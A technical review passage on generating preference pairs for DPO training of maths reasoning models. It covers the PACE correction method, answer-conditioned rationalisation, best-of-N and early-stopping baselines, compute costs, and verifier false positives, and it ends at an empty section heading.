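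Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the damage in a controlled experiment. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to the same 935 maths problems under two conditions: given only the problem, or also given the answer and asked to reason towards it. They kept only solutions with the right final answer and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, almost the same as before training, while the copy trained on answer-aware solutions scored 78.9%. On the harder AIME problems, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. Checking final answers could not have distinguished the two training sets, because every solution in both had the right one.

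Much of the harm came from the wording of the request. With the answer still visible, an instruction to derive first and state the answer afterwards raised the MATH-500 score to 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer alone therefore lowered the score by about a point. These results come from supervised fine-tuning of an already strong model, and DPO might behave differently because the rejected response also shapes each update.

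Telling the model to hide the answer is not a good fix. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about each next token of its reasoning. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its reasoning contained fewer of the answer's words but depended more on the answer by this measure, and models trained on the output did worse. Lee and colleagues' instruction to derive the answer first, which is nearly the same advice, also did worse than their neutral instructions and beat only an outright request to rationalise. Peng and colleagues had more success with a two-stage method, in which the model first outlines the kinds of step required, without any values, and then fills in the outline.

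### Correcting a failure with PACE

Rao and colleagues' correction method, PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), adds the failed attempt to the prompt. For each question in a training round, it works as follows:

1. The current model writes two solutions at temperature 1.0, and a verifier checks their final answers.
2. If both are right, the question is dropped.
3. If one is right, it becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one. Rao and colleagues call this a natural pair.
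4. If both are wrong, the model receives the problem, the first failed solution and the correct answer, and writes a new solution.
5. The new solution has to end in the correct answer and pass a second check, the consistency filter. A script deletes the final answer and keeps the reasoning. The model then completes the text by always taking the most probable next token. If the completion doesn't give the correct answer, the new solution is thrown away.
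6. A solution that passes becomes the chosen response in a synthetic pair. The rejected response is whichever of the two failures has the higher probability under the current model.

A question with a 10% pass rate reaches step 4 about 81% of the time, and without correction it would then produce no preference pair.

The correction prompt, which contains the problem, the answer and the failed attempt, is used only to generate the chosen response. The DPO loss uses the probability of that response given the problem alone. A correction can be very likely given the correction prompt but quite unlikely given only the problem. Although the model wrote the correction, it is not strictly on-policy, because the model was given the answer and the failed attempt when generating it.

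Suppose a model is asked how much change Maya gets if she buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. The first sample calculates 4 × 3 = 12, but then adds instead of subtracting and gives 20 + 12 = 32. The second subtracts the price of only one pen and gives 20 − 3 = 17. The known answer is 8, so both fail.

The prompt now contains the problem, the attempt that ended in 32, and the correct answer, 8. The model writes that four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars and that the change is 20 − 12 = 8 dollars. The correction passes because its final answer matches the given one, and the remaining reasoning still leads the model to 8 when the final answer is deleted.

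Suppose the first failure has a log-probability of −14 and the second −9. The second is more probable, so the correction is paired with the solution that ended in 17, although the model was correcting the one that ended in 32. Either of two independent samples is equally likely to be the more probable one, so this mismatch should affect about half of all corrections. Rao and colleagues argue that a correction and its failed original may share their early steps and diverge only at the error, which makes the pair more informative. That argument is much weaker when the rejected response is a different failure.

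### What the filter can catch

In the pen problem, a bad correction might read "3 + 4 = 7, and 20 − 7 = 13, so the answer is 8." Once the script deletes the final answer, the model will probably complete the reasoning with 13, and the filter will remove the correction. Another bad correction might read "4 × 3 = 12, and 12 − 4 = 8." This makes no sense as a calculation of Maya's change, but it leads to 8 and would probably pass. The filter tests whether the reasoning is enough to produce the answer, not whether it is valid. It also seems to miss cases where the reasoning states the answer early, since the script deletes only the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that 47% of their answer-aware solutions gave the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the unaided ones.

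Rao and colleagues publish a correction of this kind. The problem is to find the absolute value of a + z, where a = 2 and z = −i, and the correct answer is √5. The correction instead computes the absolute value of −1 + 2i, which is also √5. An earlier step drops a minus sign, but the solution still reaches a = 2.

PACE's filter requires that a model be able to recover the answer from the reasoning. Sound reasoning meets this requirement, but so does reasoning that merely encodes the answer. Peng and colleagues, who also measured how easily a model can recover the answer, treat an unusually high value as a sign of the latter.

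The correction prompt is another reason for caution. Rao and colleagues write that the model has to identify where its attempt went wrong, but in the prompt they print, they tell it not to explain the earlier mistake and to make sure its steps lead to the correct answer. These instructions are close to the kind of request that caused most of the harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

### What the ablations can show

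Rao and colleagues removed parts of PACE one at a time and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each reduced version. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 |
| Two samples, no correction | 21.7 |
| Full PACE | 22.2 |
| PACE without the consistency filter | 21.0 |
| PACE without the failed attempt in the prompt | 18.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the corrections alone | 11.0 |

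Correcting with only the answer in view removed almost the whole benefit of training, and did much worse than not correcting at all. Leaving out the filter also put the score below that of plain sampling, though only by 0.7 points. The full method's lead over plain sampling is 0.5 points, the same as the standard deviation that Rao and colleagues report for each of those two scores over three training runs. They give no spread for the ablated versions. The evidence that the failed attempt matters is therefore fairly strong, at least for this model, while the evidence for the filter is suggestive. (PACE's main selling point is its low cost compared with drawing 16 samples, which is a separate matter.)

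The failed attempt seems to matter surprisingly much for Llama, given that corrections seem to make up a small part of its training data. PACE produced 6,197 pairs on average, and plain sampling with N = 2 produced 5,246. If both produced about the same number of natural pairs, only 15% of PACE's pairs are corrections. A separate snapshot of the training data in the same paper gives 6,159 and 4,221, which would put the share at 31%. Either way, most pairs should have been natural, yet changing the correction prompt to show only the answer lowered the score by 4.2 points. Perhaps this change let through so many more corrections that they far outnumbered the natural pairs, or perhaps a few hundred rationalised solutions are enough to do serious harm. Rao and colleagues don't report how many pairs the answer-only version produced, so it is hard to tell which. By the same estimate, corrections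 make up about two-thirds of the pairs for Qwen3-4B, so the ablation would have been more informative on that model.

The ablation also doesn't explain why seeing the failed attempt helps. Rao and colleagues think that it forces the model to compare the two lines of reasoning, which keeps it from just rationalising the answer. Alternatively, seeing its own earlier text may lead the model to write the correction in its usual format and wording, which would make the correction more probable under the policy. Showing the model a failed attempt at a different problem would help to distinguish between these explanations.

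Supervised fine-tuning scored 11.0, well below the untrained model. Rao and colleagues conclude that the contrast with a rejected response is essential. But Lee and colleagues found that supervised training on answer-aware solutions is harmful, so the low score may reflect the quality of the corrections as much as the missing contrast. STaR did improve a model with a similar recipe, but that model was far weaker, and Lee and colleagues found that the amount of harm depends on the model.

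### Other kinds of help

ExPO is a counterexample to PACE's poor result with the answer alone. In its DPO version, the model sees the question and the correct answer and writes an explanation, which becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is an ordinary attempt made without the answer. Zhou and colleagues compared using these explanations as the chosen responses with using expert-written solutions, on two models with 3 billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

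| Model and data | MATH, own explanation | MATH, expert solution | GSM8K, own explanation | GSM8K, expert solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fixed | 45.7 | 38.7 | 71.2 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refreshed | 50.2 | 53.6 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fixed | 54.3 | 43.7 | 80.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, refreshed | 60.4 | 49.3 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

The model's own explanation did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Regenerating the data with the current model during training helped in every case.

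Zhou and colleagues explain the result with two conditions for a good chosen response. It should be probable under the current policy, and its reasoning should make the correct answer more likely than the model's ordinary attempts do. Expert solutions meet the second condition but tend to be terse and unlike anything the model would write. With them as chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero but the model learned little. Zhou and colleagues say a small rise in the expert solution's probability is enough to make the loss small. This can't be the full explanation, because DPO scores each response relative to the reference, so both start with the same score however improbable they are. More likely, very improbable text has a lot of room to gain log-probability from superficial changes in style.

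These results don't directly contradict PACE's ablation. They show that an answer-only explanation can be a better chosen response than an expert's solution. Rao and colleagues asked whether using such an explanation is better than leaving the problem out, and on their model it was not.

A corrector can also be given more than the final answer. In *InT* (2026), the model receives its failed attempt and a full reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step only. For the pen problem, it would keep 4 × 3 = 12 and replace the addition with an instruction to subtract the cost from 20. *InT* guards directly against leakage by discarding replacements that contain the final answer, while PACE has no such direct guard.

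*EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims in long texts, makes the narrowest correction. It copies the model's entire failed transcript, changes only the wrong verdicts, and uses the result as the chosen response. A program confirms that nothing else differs. This produced 794 pairs. The method works because a verdict is a label with few possible values. However, the reasoning before each label is unchanged, so it may still support the old verdict.

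Other methods use a teacher, usually a stronger model. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026), the teacher supplies only a hint, which the student uses to rewrite its own failed answer. In CLAIR, a stronger model revises the weaker model's answer. *BOUND* (2026) also has the teacher do the rewriting, but for models that search for information in several steps. The teacher receives the student's faulty step and the evidence gathered up to that point, and writes a better step, which is paired with the student's original. When the student has correctly stopped and answered, its answer is the chosen response, and the rejected one is an artificial step that continues the search unnecessarily.

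Dong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *TaoSR1*, use a stronger model only where sampling fails. Their own model grades how well a product matches a search on the shopping site Taobao, on a four-level scale, and gives its reasoning. They sample several responses per example. If at least one is right, they pair a right response with a wrong one picked at random. If none is right, they use a correct response from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, as the chosen response and one of their own model's failures as the rejected one. This step recovered about half of the examples on which every attempt had failed.

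These approaches give the corrector quite different information:

| Method | Who writes the correction | What the writer sees besides the problem | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | The model itself | Correct answer | Full solution |
| ExPO, Zhou and colleagues | The model itself | Correct answer | Full solution |
| PACE, Rao and colleagues | The model itself | Correct answer and a failed attempt | Full solution |
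| *InT* | The model itself | Reference solution and a failed attempt | One step |
| *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* | The model itself | Teacher's hint and a failed attempt | Full response |
| *BOUND* | A teacher | The failed step and earlier evidence | One step |
| TaoSR1's hard cases, Dong and colleagues | A stronger model | Correct label | Full response |

In TaoSR1, the oracle, DeepSeek-R1, replaces the failed attempt rather than correcting it, because the procedure doesn't show it that attempt. Its response can usefully add knowledge that the smaller model lacks. Dong and colleagues report that five attempts were all wrong on 13.7% of examples, all right on 64.1% and mixed on 22.2%. If the oracle recovers half of the all-wrong examples, and each recovered or mixed example gives one pair, about a quarter of the pairs contain text from DeepSeek-R1.

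Dong and colleagues didn't test the oracle pairs separately, so it is unclear how much those pairs contribute. They measure performance by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the four levels and then averages the results. DPO on both kinds of pair raised macro-F1 from 60.0 to 65.0. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised it to 67.1, compared with 66.8 for reinforcement learning without the DPO stage. They justify the DPO stage mainly by the hard cases that only the oracle can solve, but it adds only 0.3 points when reinforcement learning follows.

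Using a stronger model did not remove the original problem either. Dong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the chosen responses for the hard cases with the correct label in view, often gave reasoning that contradicted the label. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples seems to have helped, since disagreement between the reasoning and the verdict was 30% less common among the final model's errors than among the DPO model's.

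## Does correction beat best-of-N sampling, and what does each cost?

Rao and colleagues report that PACE, their correction method, matches or beats sampling sixteen responses per question in about a fifth of the generation time. This roughly holds on their three main models, although PACE is 0.3 points behind on one of them. In one test on a much smaller model, sampling sixteen responses scored 2.2 points higher. On the main models, plain sampling with two or four responses per question comes close to PACE in both accuracy and time, so most of the time saved comes from sampling less and only a small part from correcting.

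### Accuracy on three models

Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for four rounds of 40,000 questions each and compared PACE with plain sampling at 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per question. They capped responses at 4,000 tokens and trained for two passes over each round's pairs.

The score is average accuracy over five maths benchmarks: MATH, Minerva Math, Gaokao 2023 En, OlympiadBench and AMC 23. The score on AMC 23, which is very small, is itself an average over eight sampled answers per question. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs. Llama's score at N = 16 comes from a separate round-by-round record, which doesn't include standard deviations.

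| Model | N = 2 | N = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 20.7 | 22.2 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 57.5 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 0.2 | 57.6 ± 0.7 |

PACE has the highest score on two models and is 0.3 points behind N = 16 on Qwen3-4B, but the differences are small. On Qwen3-8B, PACE leads N = 16 by 0.7 points, which is no larger than the spread of PACE's own score. That lead comes almost entirely from two of the five benchmarks, and on one of those, plain sampling with N = 2 matched PACE (70.1, with a spread of more than 2 points for both). Rao and colleagues attribute the narrow margins on the Qwen3 models to saturation, since these models had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning and had little left to gain.

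Which method does better also depends on the number of training rounds. After one round on Llama, sampling sixteen answers did better, with 21.5 against 19.8 for PACE. PACE then improved every round, while the N = 16 model got worse. Rao and colleagues think that PACE's consistency filter holds it back at first by rejecting lucky guesses, while N = 16 collects more and more flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

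### What one question costs

PACE always generates two responses, and generates a third only if both fail. With a pass rate of p and independent samples, both fail with probability (1 − p)², so the expected number of generations per question is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{generations}]=2+(1-p)^2$$

At a pass rate of 0.3, both samples fail 49% of the time, so PACE takes 2.49 generations per question on average. Sixteen samples take 6.4 times as many. PACE takes the most generations, 3, on a question the model never solves, which lowers the ratio to about 5.3. On a question the model always solves, the ratio is 8. A real dataset mixes pass rates, which raises the average slightly. If half the questions had a pass rate of 0 and the other half 0.6, the mean pass rate would still be 0.3, but PACE would average 2.58 generations.

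The formula counts every generation as equal and leaves out several other costs:

- The correction prompt includes the failed attempt, so the model has up to 4,000 more tokens to read before it starts writing.
- The consistency filter makes the model complete each correction a second time without its final answer.
- Choosing the rejected response requires the log-probabilities of both failures.
- The correction cannot start until the verifier has checked both samples, whereas sixteen independent samples can run in parallel.

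The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The measured times cover the whole pipeline and are multiples of PACE's time on Qwen3-4B. The last column is the time multiplied by 40,000 questions and divided by the number of pairs.

| Method | Average score | Pairs | Time | Time per usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | – | – | – |
| N = 2 | 56.7 ± 0.4 | 3,403 | 1.4 | 16.5 |
| N = 4 | 56.5 ± 0.2 | 6,073 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
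| N = 8 | 56.9 ± 0.0 | 10,211 | 4.8 | 18.8 |
| N = 16 | 56.9 ± 0.2 | 10,543 | 7.2 | 27.3 |
| PACE | 57.6 ± 0.7 | 9,028 | 1.7 | 7.5 |

Rao and colleagues report the time "per sample" but don't define a sample. The time rises about fivefold between N = 2 and N = 16, which makes sense if a sample is a question.

PACE is 4.2 times as fast as N = 16 here, 5.2 times as fast on Qwen3-4B and about 5 times as fast on Llama. All three figures are below 5.3, which was supposed to be the lowest speedup. This is partly because large batches are efficient, so sixteen samples take about 5 times as long as two rather than 8 times. The computation that the formula leaves out may account for some of the rest.

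The times also give a rough estimate of how often correction works. PACE takes 21% longer than N = 2 on Qwen3-8B. If all the extra time was spent on third generations, about 43% of the questions, or 17,000, reached the correction step. PACE has about 5,600 more pairs than N = 2, so roughly a third of the corrections would have passed the checks. The share that passed is probably somewhat higher, because the filter and the longer prompts also take time, which would mean fewer questions reached correction.

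### Cost per usable pair

Time per usable pair is a fairer measure than time per question, because a fast method that produces few pairs may not save any time. By this measure, PACE is about 1.9 times as fast as best-of-N sampling with N = 16 on Llama, 3.6 times as fast on Qwen3-8B and 6.2 times as fast on Qwen3-4B.

The difference comes from the number of pairs. On Llama, N = 16 produced 16,241 pairs and PACE produced 6,197, which cancels more than half of PACE's fivefold saving in time. On Qwen3-4B, PACE produced more pairs than N = 16 (10,717 against 8,964), presumably because that model is better at writing corrections that pass the filter.

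Extra pairs don't seem to help much, though. Four samples per question on Qwen3-4B gave 5,127 pairs and a score of 57.5 ± 0.4. PACE gave twice as many pairs and also scored 57.5. It took 1.0 units of time against 1.2 for the four samples, which were the fastest baseline with equal accuracy. PACE therefore saved 17% of the time, and the 6.2-fold difference in compute per pair had no visible effect on the model.

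### Is the gain from correcting or from sampling less?

PACE differs from sampling with N = 16 in two ways, since it draws fewer samples and also corrects failures. Comparing it with plain sampling at N = 2 separates the effects of these differences. Plain sampling at N = 2 takes about the same time as PACE and scores 0.5 to 0.9 points lower on the three models. On Llama, it gained 3.8 points over the untrained model, compared with 4.3 for PACE. On Qwen3-8B, it gained 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 for PACE.

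Only the Qwen3-4B difference (0.8 points, with spreads of 0.2 and 0.3) is clearly larger than the variation between runs. But all three differences favour PACE, so correction probably helps a little.

PACE also has more pairs than N = 2, which could explain its lead. Rao and colleagues checked this by training Llama on exactly 5,000 pairs from each method.

| Method | Average score with 5,000 pairs |
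|---|---|
| N = 2 | 21.3 |
| N = 4 | 21.3 |
| N = 8 | 21.4 |
| N = 16 | 21.4 |
| PACE | 21.9 |

PACE's lead is still about half a point, which suggests that the corrections themselves help, and not just the larger dataset. But Rao and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores, and the standard deviation for this model in their main results is also half a point. They overstate the result when they call it "definitive evidence" that how the pairs are made matters more than how many samples they come from.

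With the amount of data held equal, the number of samples made no difference, although they write that N = 4 does better than N = 2 in this test and that N = 16 falls back. This result counts against their argument that pairs from large samples are worse. It fits better with the idea that N = 16 hurts Llama by adding particular pairs, which a random sample of 5,000 would dilute, or by training for longer on more data.

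### A smaller model and reinforcement learning

Qwen3-0.6B is a much smaller model that can answer directly or, in its "thinking" mode, write a long chain of reasoning first. Rao and colleagues trained it with DPO in both modes, and with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, in thinking mode. The scores are again averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | PACE |
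|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no long reasoning | 33.7 | 34.5 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 34.1 |
| DPO, long reasoning | 37.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 40.6 |
| GRPO, long reasoning | 33.4 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 34.4 |

Without long reasoning, each increase in the number of samples improved results, and N = 16 beat PACE by 2.2 points. This result is the clearest evidence against the claim that heavy sampling is wasteful. Rao and colleagues point out that N = 16 did slightly worse than N = 8 in the other two settings, but they don't discuss this setting.

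One possible reason is that the experiment was short. The appendix describes a single training round on 7,500 MATH problems, and PACE was also behind N = 16 on Llama after the first round. The DPO runs may not have had the same limits, though, because the same appendix lists 7,500 problems for GRPO and 40,000 questions for DPO. Another possibility is that such a small model writes poor corrections.

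With long reasoning, PACE did much better. It matched the best baseline, N = 8, and beat N = 2 by 3 points, a larger margin than on any of the bigger models. A thinking model's responses are long, so PACE would also save more compute on generation.

The GRPO results are hard to interpret. The scores don't rise steadily with N, and they vary by only about 2 points. In the set-up, Rao and colleagues give the reward (1 for a matching final answer, 0 otherwise) and the sampling settings, but don't explain how they use correction in an algorithm that learns from groups of responses rather than pairs. They say GRPO did badly here because the training set was small and easy and they ran only one round. They describe the experiment as a check on generalisation, not as evidence that PACE beats well-tuned reinforcement learning.

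### Effects outside mathematics

Rao and colleagues also tested whether training Llama on maths damaged its other abilities. They used BBH for difficult reasoning, MMLU for general knowledge, and TruthfulQA for whether the model repeats common misconceptions.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BBH | Code | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.2 | 51.7 | 68.6 | 37.7 | 53.5 |
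| N = 2 | 58.1 | 53.9 | 68.4 | 38.8 | 54.8 |
| N = 8 | 57.0 | 52.7 | 68.4 | 37.9 | 54.0 |
| PACE | 59.1 | 55.3 | 68.3 | 38.2 | 55.2 |

Maths training helped a little on other tasks, but it helped least at N = 8. The paper describes the lower scores at N = 8 as an "alignment tax", a term for general ability lost through preference training. But N = 8 did better than the untrained model on everything except MMLU, where all three trained models lost 0.2 or 0.3 points. PACE's average is 0.4 points above that of N = 2, but without spreads we can't judge whether that difference is meaningful.

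Rao and colleagues used only mathematical training data and tested GRPO only on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and they name both as limits of their work. They leave code and open-ended tasks to future research. Open-ended tasks would need a different correction step because they have no known answer to put in the prompt.

### A missing baseline: stopping once there is a pair

Every baseline in the PACE experiments draws a fixed number of samples, even for a question where the first two already make a pair. A sampler that stops as soon as it has one right and one wrong solution needs 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 draws on average, where p is the probability that a sampled solution is right. Li and colleagues derived this formula for reinforcement learning. The table compares the expected number of generations per usable pair, assuming a third of PACE's corrections pass its checks.

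| Pass rate | PACE | Stop at the first pair | Fixed N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| 0.01 | 8.6 | 100 | 108 |

Stopping early takes slightly less compute than correcting at pass rates down to about 0.2, and it needs no correction prompt or filter. Correction saves a lot of compute on questions that the model almost never solves, but corrections are also most likely to be unsound on these questions, and an acceptance rate of a third may be too optimistic. Rao and colleagues say that PACE needs less compute as the model improves, because fewer questions need a third generation. This is true per question, but the compute per pair rises again once most questions are easy, because a question with two correct solutions has no wrong answer to reject.

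Several reinforcement learning papers develop the idea of stopping early. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) describes an algorithm that decides after every few samples whether to complete the prompt's group, abandon the prompt, or continue a little longer. Suppose every pass rate was equally likely beforehand and the first four samples all failed. The next four samples then have a 44% chance of including a success, while four samples on a new prompt have a 60% chance of including both a success and a failure, so it makes sense to move on. PACE makes a similar decision after two samples, but if both fail, it generates a correction.

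*Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) first draws a few samples for every prompt to estimate its pass rate, then gives each remaining sample to the prompt where it adds the most expected benefit. Each extra sample for a prompt adds less benefit than the one before, so this greedy procedure finds the best allocation given the estimates. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives hard prompts more samples. It criticises the common practice of drawing the same number for every prompt and discarding prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, because this limits training to problems of medium difficulty.

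Deciding after each sample whether to draw another is slow on hardware built for parallel work. *BEACON*, which also decides when to stop sampling, found that drawing eight samples at a time on maths problems was 2.85 times as fast as drawing one at a time. However, drawing eight at a time used 19.4 samples on average instead of 15.8, and 65% more memory.

### Predicting which prompts to sample at all

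An algorithm that can predict a prompt's pass rate can skip the prompt without generating anything. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) keeps a running estimate for each prompt from its results earlier in training, so the prediction needs no extra calls to the model. The estimate is unreliable for prompts the model has rarely seen. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to carry information from one prompt to another, and matches or beats selection by sampling with up to 69% less generation.

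A predicted pass rate can also determine how many samples each prompt gets. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) divides a fixed budget between prompts to make the gradient less noisy, and updates its predictions because pass rates shift as the model changes. *TRACE* (2026), which trains multi-turn agents, estimates the chance that a given number of attempts will include both a success and a failure. It gives each prompt either no attempts or at least two, since a single attempt has nothing to be compared with. All of these results come from reinforcement learning, not DPO.

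### Selecting questions for preference data

The most direct test with preference pairs is DOTA, a method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, designed to choose questions before generating any responses to them. It works as follows:

1. The model generates pairs for a random 3% of the questions. DOTA uses them to adjust an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, so that questions leading to similar pairs end up close together.
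2. DOTA groups all the questions into clusters.
3. It samples some questions from one cluster, generates two responses to each, and lets a reward model decide which is better.
4. It scores each pair by log π(rejected) − log π(chosen), which is high when the model prefers the worse response. These probabilities are already available from generation.
5. It picks the next cluster by its average score plus a bonus for clusters it has rarely visited, and repeats this until it has pairs for 30% of the questions. Then it trains the model and starts the next of three rounds.

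Zhang and colleagues measured total compute, including training, in EFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). These are the results for Llama-3-8B on questions from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The objective score averages nine benchmarks in general knowledge, maths and code, and the open-ended score averages four benchmarks in which a model judges the answers.

| Questions answered | Pairs used for training | Compute | Objective | Open-ended |
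|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| All | 30%, by reward gaps | 11.3 | 41.6 | 60.0 |
| All | 30%, by DOTA's score | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| 30%, random | All of those | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| 30%, chosen by DOTA | All of those | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |

DOTA matched training on all the questions with less than a third of the compute. It beat training on a random 30% of the questions by 3.5 and 4.7 points, with almost the same compute. The results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B were similar. By contrast, Oh and colleagues found that selection rarely beat random pairs, though they tested a different selection rule.

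The theory behind DOTA's score is weaker than the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs with a higher score produce larger gradients. But early in a round, the weight in the DPO gradient is close to one half for every pair, so the size of the gradient depends on how steeply the log-probability difference changes with the parameters, which the size of the difference doesn't determine. The score also adds up log-probabilities without correcting for length, so it favours pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one. Zhang and colleagues warn that the clusters may be unreliable for unusual questions, and that the judge models may share the reward model's biases.

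Their figures also show how much of the bill is training. Going from all the pairs to 30% of them, with generation unchanged, saved 9.0 EFLOPs. Training on all of them therefore cost about 12.9, and generating and scoring two responses per question cost about 6.9. When a method generates only two or three responses per question, training can cost more than generation, and fewer pairs would then save more than cheaper ones. PACE's cost formula doesn't include training at all. (In the PACE experiments most questions gave no pair, so training was probably a smaller share.)

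*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed. For each prompt, 30 language models write a response, and a reward model predicts each response's quality and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The pipeline then sends two responses to a judge. The best selection rules pick a pair that is likely to differ a lot in quality, and they matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. This is valuable when people do the labelling, but with a verifier, labels cost almost nothing, and the pipeline still generates all 30 responses.

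*Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, an earlier paper by Rao and others (2025), selects training questions to match the model's current ability during iterative DPO for maths. It reports better results than several alternatives while using less data, with substantial gains on competition problems but only marginal ones on easy sets such as GSM8K.

### Are hard prompts worth the money?

Correction saves the most compute over sampling on prompts where the model nearly always fails. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* gives a reason to doubt that such prompts are worth training on. It ranks chat prompts by difficulty, measured by the average reward of ten responses, and trains models with DPO on different parts of the ranking. Tulu-3-8B, a fine-tuned Llama model, had a length-controlled win rate of 18.1% on AlpacaEval 2 before this training. Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts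 raised it to 24.2%, while equally large random sets of easier prompts raised it to 29.5% on average. Training on only the easiest 30% raised it to 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full set.

Two ways of getting better chosen responses, drawing 20 samples instead of 5 for the hard prompts and taking the response from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, brought no clear improvement. One version with the larger model's responses fell to 26.1%. If this held for mathematics, correcting failed answers to the hardest questions would add little, even if the corrections took little compute.

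There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to PACE. A low average reward on a chat prompt isn't the same as a low pass rate on a maths problem, which definitely has a correct solution. And the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Rao and colleagues also used, learned about equally well from hard and easy prompts (34.3% and 34.8%). Ranking the prompts also requires generating ten responses to each, so discarding the hard ones saves compute in training but not in generation, unless the ranking comes from another model. That may be possible, since the Tulu and Llama rankings had a correlation of 0.68.

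## What happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers?

A verifier that compares final answers sometimes accepts a response that is wrong or that reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning. If such a false positive becomes the chosen response, training makes its faulty reasoning more likely. Rao and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they sampled sixteen times on a question asking for the reciprocal of the decimal part of √2. The correct answer is √2 + 1, or about 2.414. One response calculates 2.42, breaks down into strings of unrelated words, and then ends with 2.414, which the verifier accepts.

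### The risk for one prompt

Let a be the chance that a response is really correct, and e the chance that the verifier accepts an incorrect one. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, it accepts a share a + (1 − a)e of all responses, and (1 − a)e of these are mistakes. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{wrong}\,|\,\text{accepted})=\frac{(1-a)\,e}{a+(1-a)\,e}$$

If the verifier accepts 5% of incorrect responses (e = 0.05), about 5% of accepted responses are false positives when the model succeeds half the time, and about 49% are when it succeeds 5% of the time. The verifier's error rate is the same in both cases, but the model produces far fewer correct responses and almost twice as many incorrect ones on the harder prompt.

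The formula does not depend on the number of samples N, so on a fixed prompt, an accepted response picked at random is as likely to be a false positive after 2 samples as after 200. But taking more samples changes which prompts enter the data. Suppose a collection has 1,000 prompts with a = 0.5 and 1,000 with a = 0.05, and e is again 0.05. Two samples per prompt give about 675 pairs, and 16% of the chosen responses are false positives. Sixteen samples give about 1,806 pairs and 24% false positives, because most of the hard prompts now produce a pair.

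### Prompts first solved at the Nth attempt

Rao and colleagues prove that, for the prompts a larger budget adds, the expected risk that the first accepted response is a false positive rises with N, the attempt at which the verifier accepts it. A long run of failures is evidence that a is low, and the risk is high when a is low.

The proof treats a as unknown and, before any sampling, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It then averages the risk over the values of a that remain plausible after one acceptance in N attempts. Rao and colleagues leave the answer as an integral, but it simplifies to

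$$\frac{Ne}{1+Ne}$$

With e = 0.05, the risk is 9% at N = 2, 29% at N = 8 and 44% at N = 16. They also give a cruder version that uses only the most likely value of a. It puts the risk at 100% from N = 20 onwards, since the verifier's mistakes alone would produce one acceptance in twenty. That seems too pessimistic, because a prompt with a modest success rate can also yield few correct answers by chance.

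The proposition assumes that e is the same for every prompt. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a guess passes more often on a multiple-choice question than on an open-ended one. If hard problems tend to have answers that are difficult to guess, the risk would rise more slowly than the formula suggests. If the question set contains many problems the model almost never solves, the risk would be higher.

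### What people found when they read the accepted solutions

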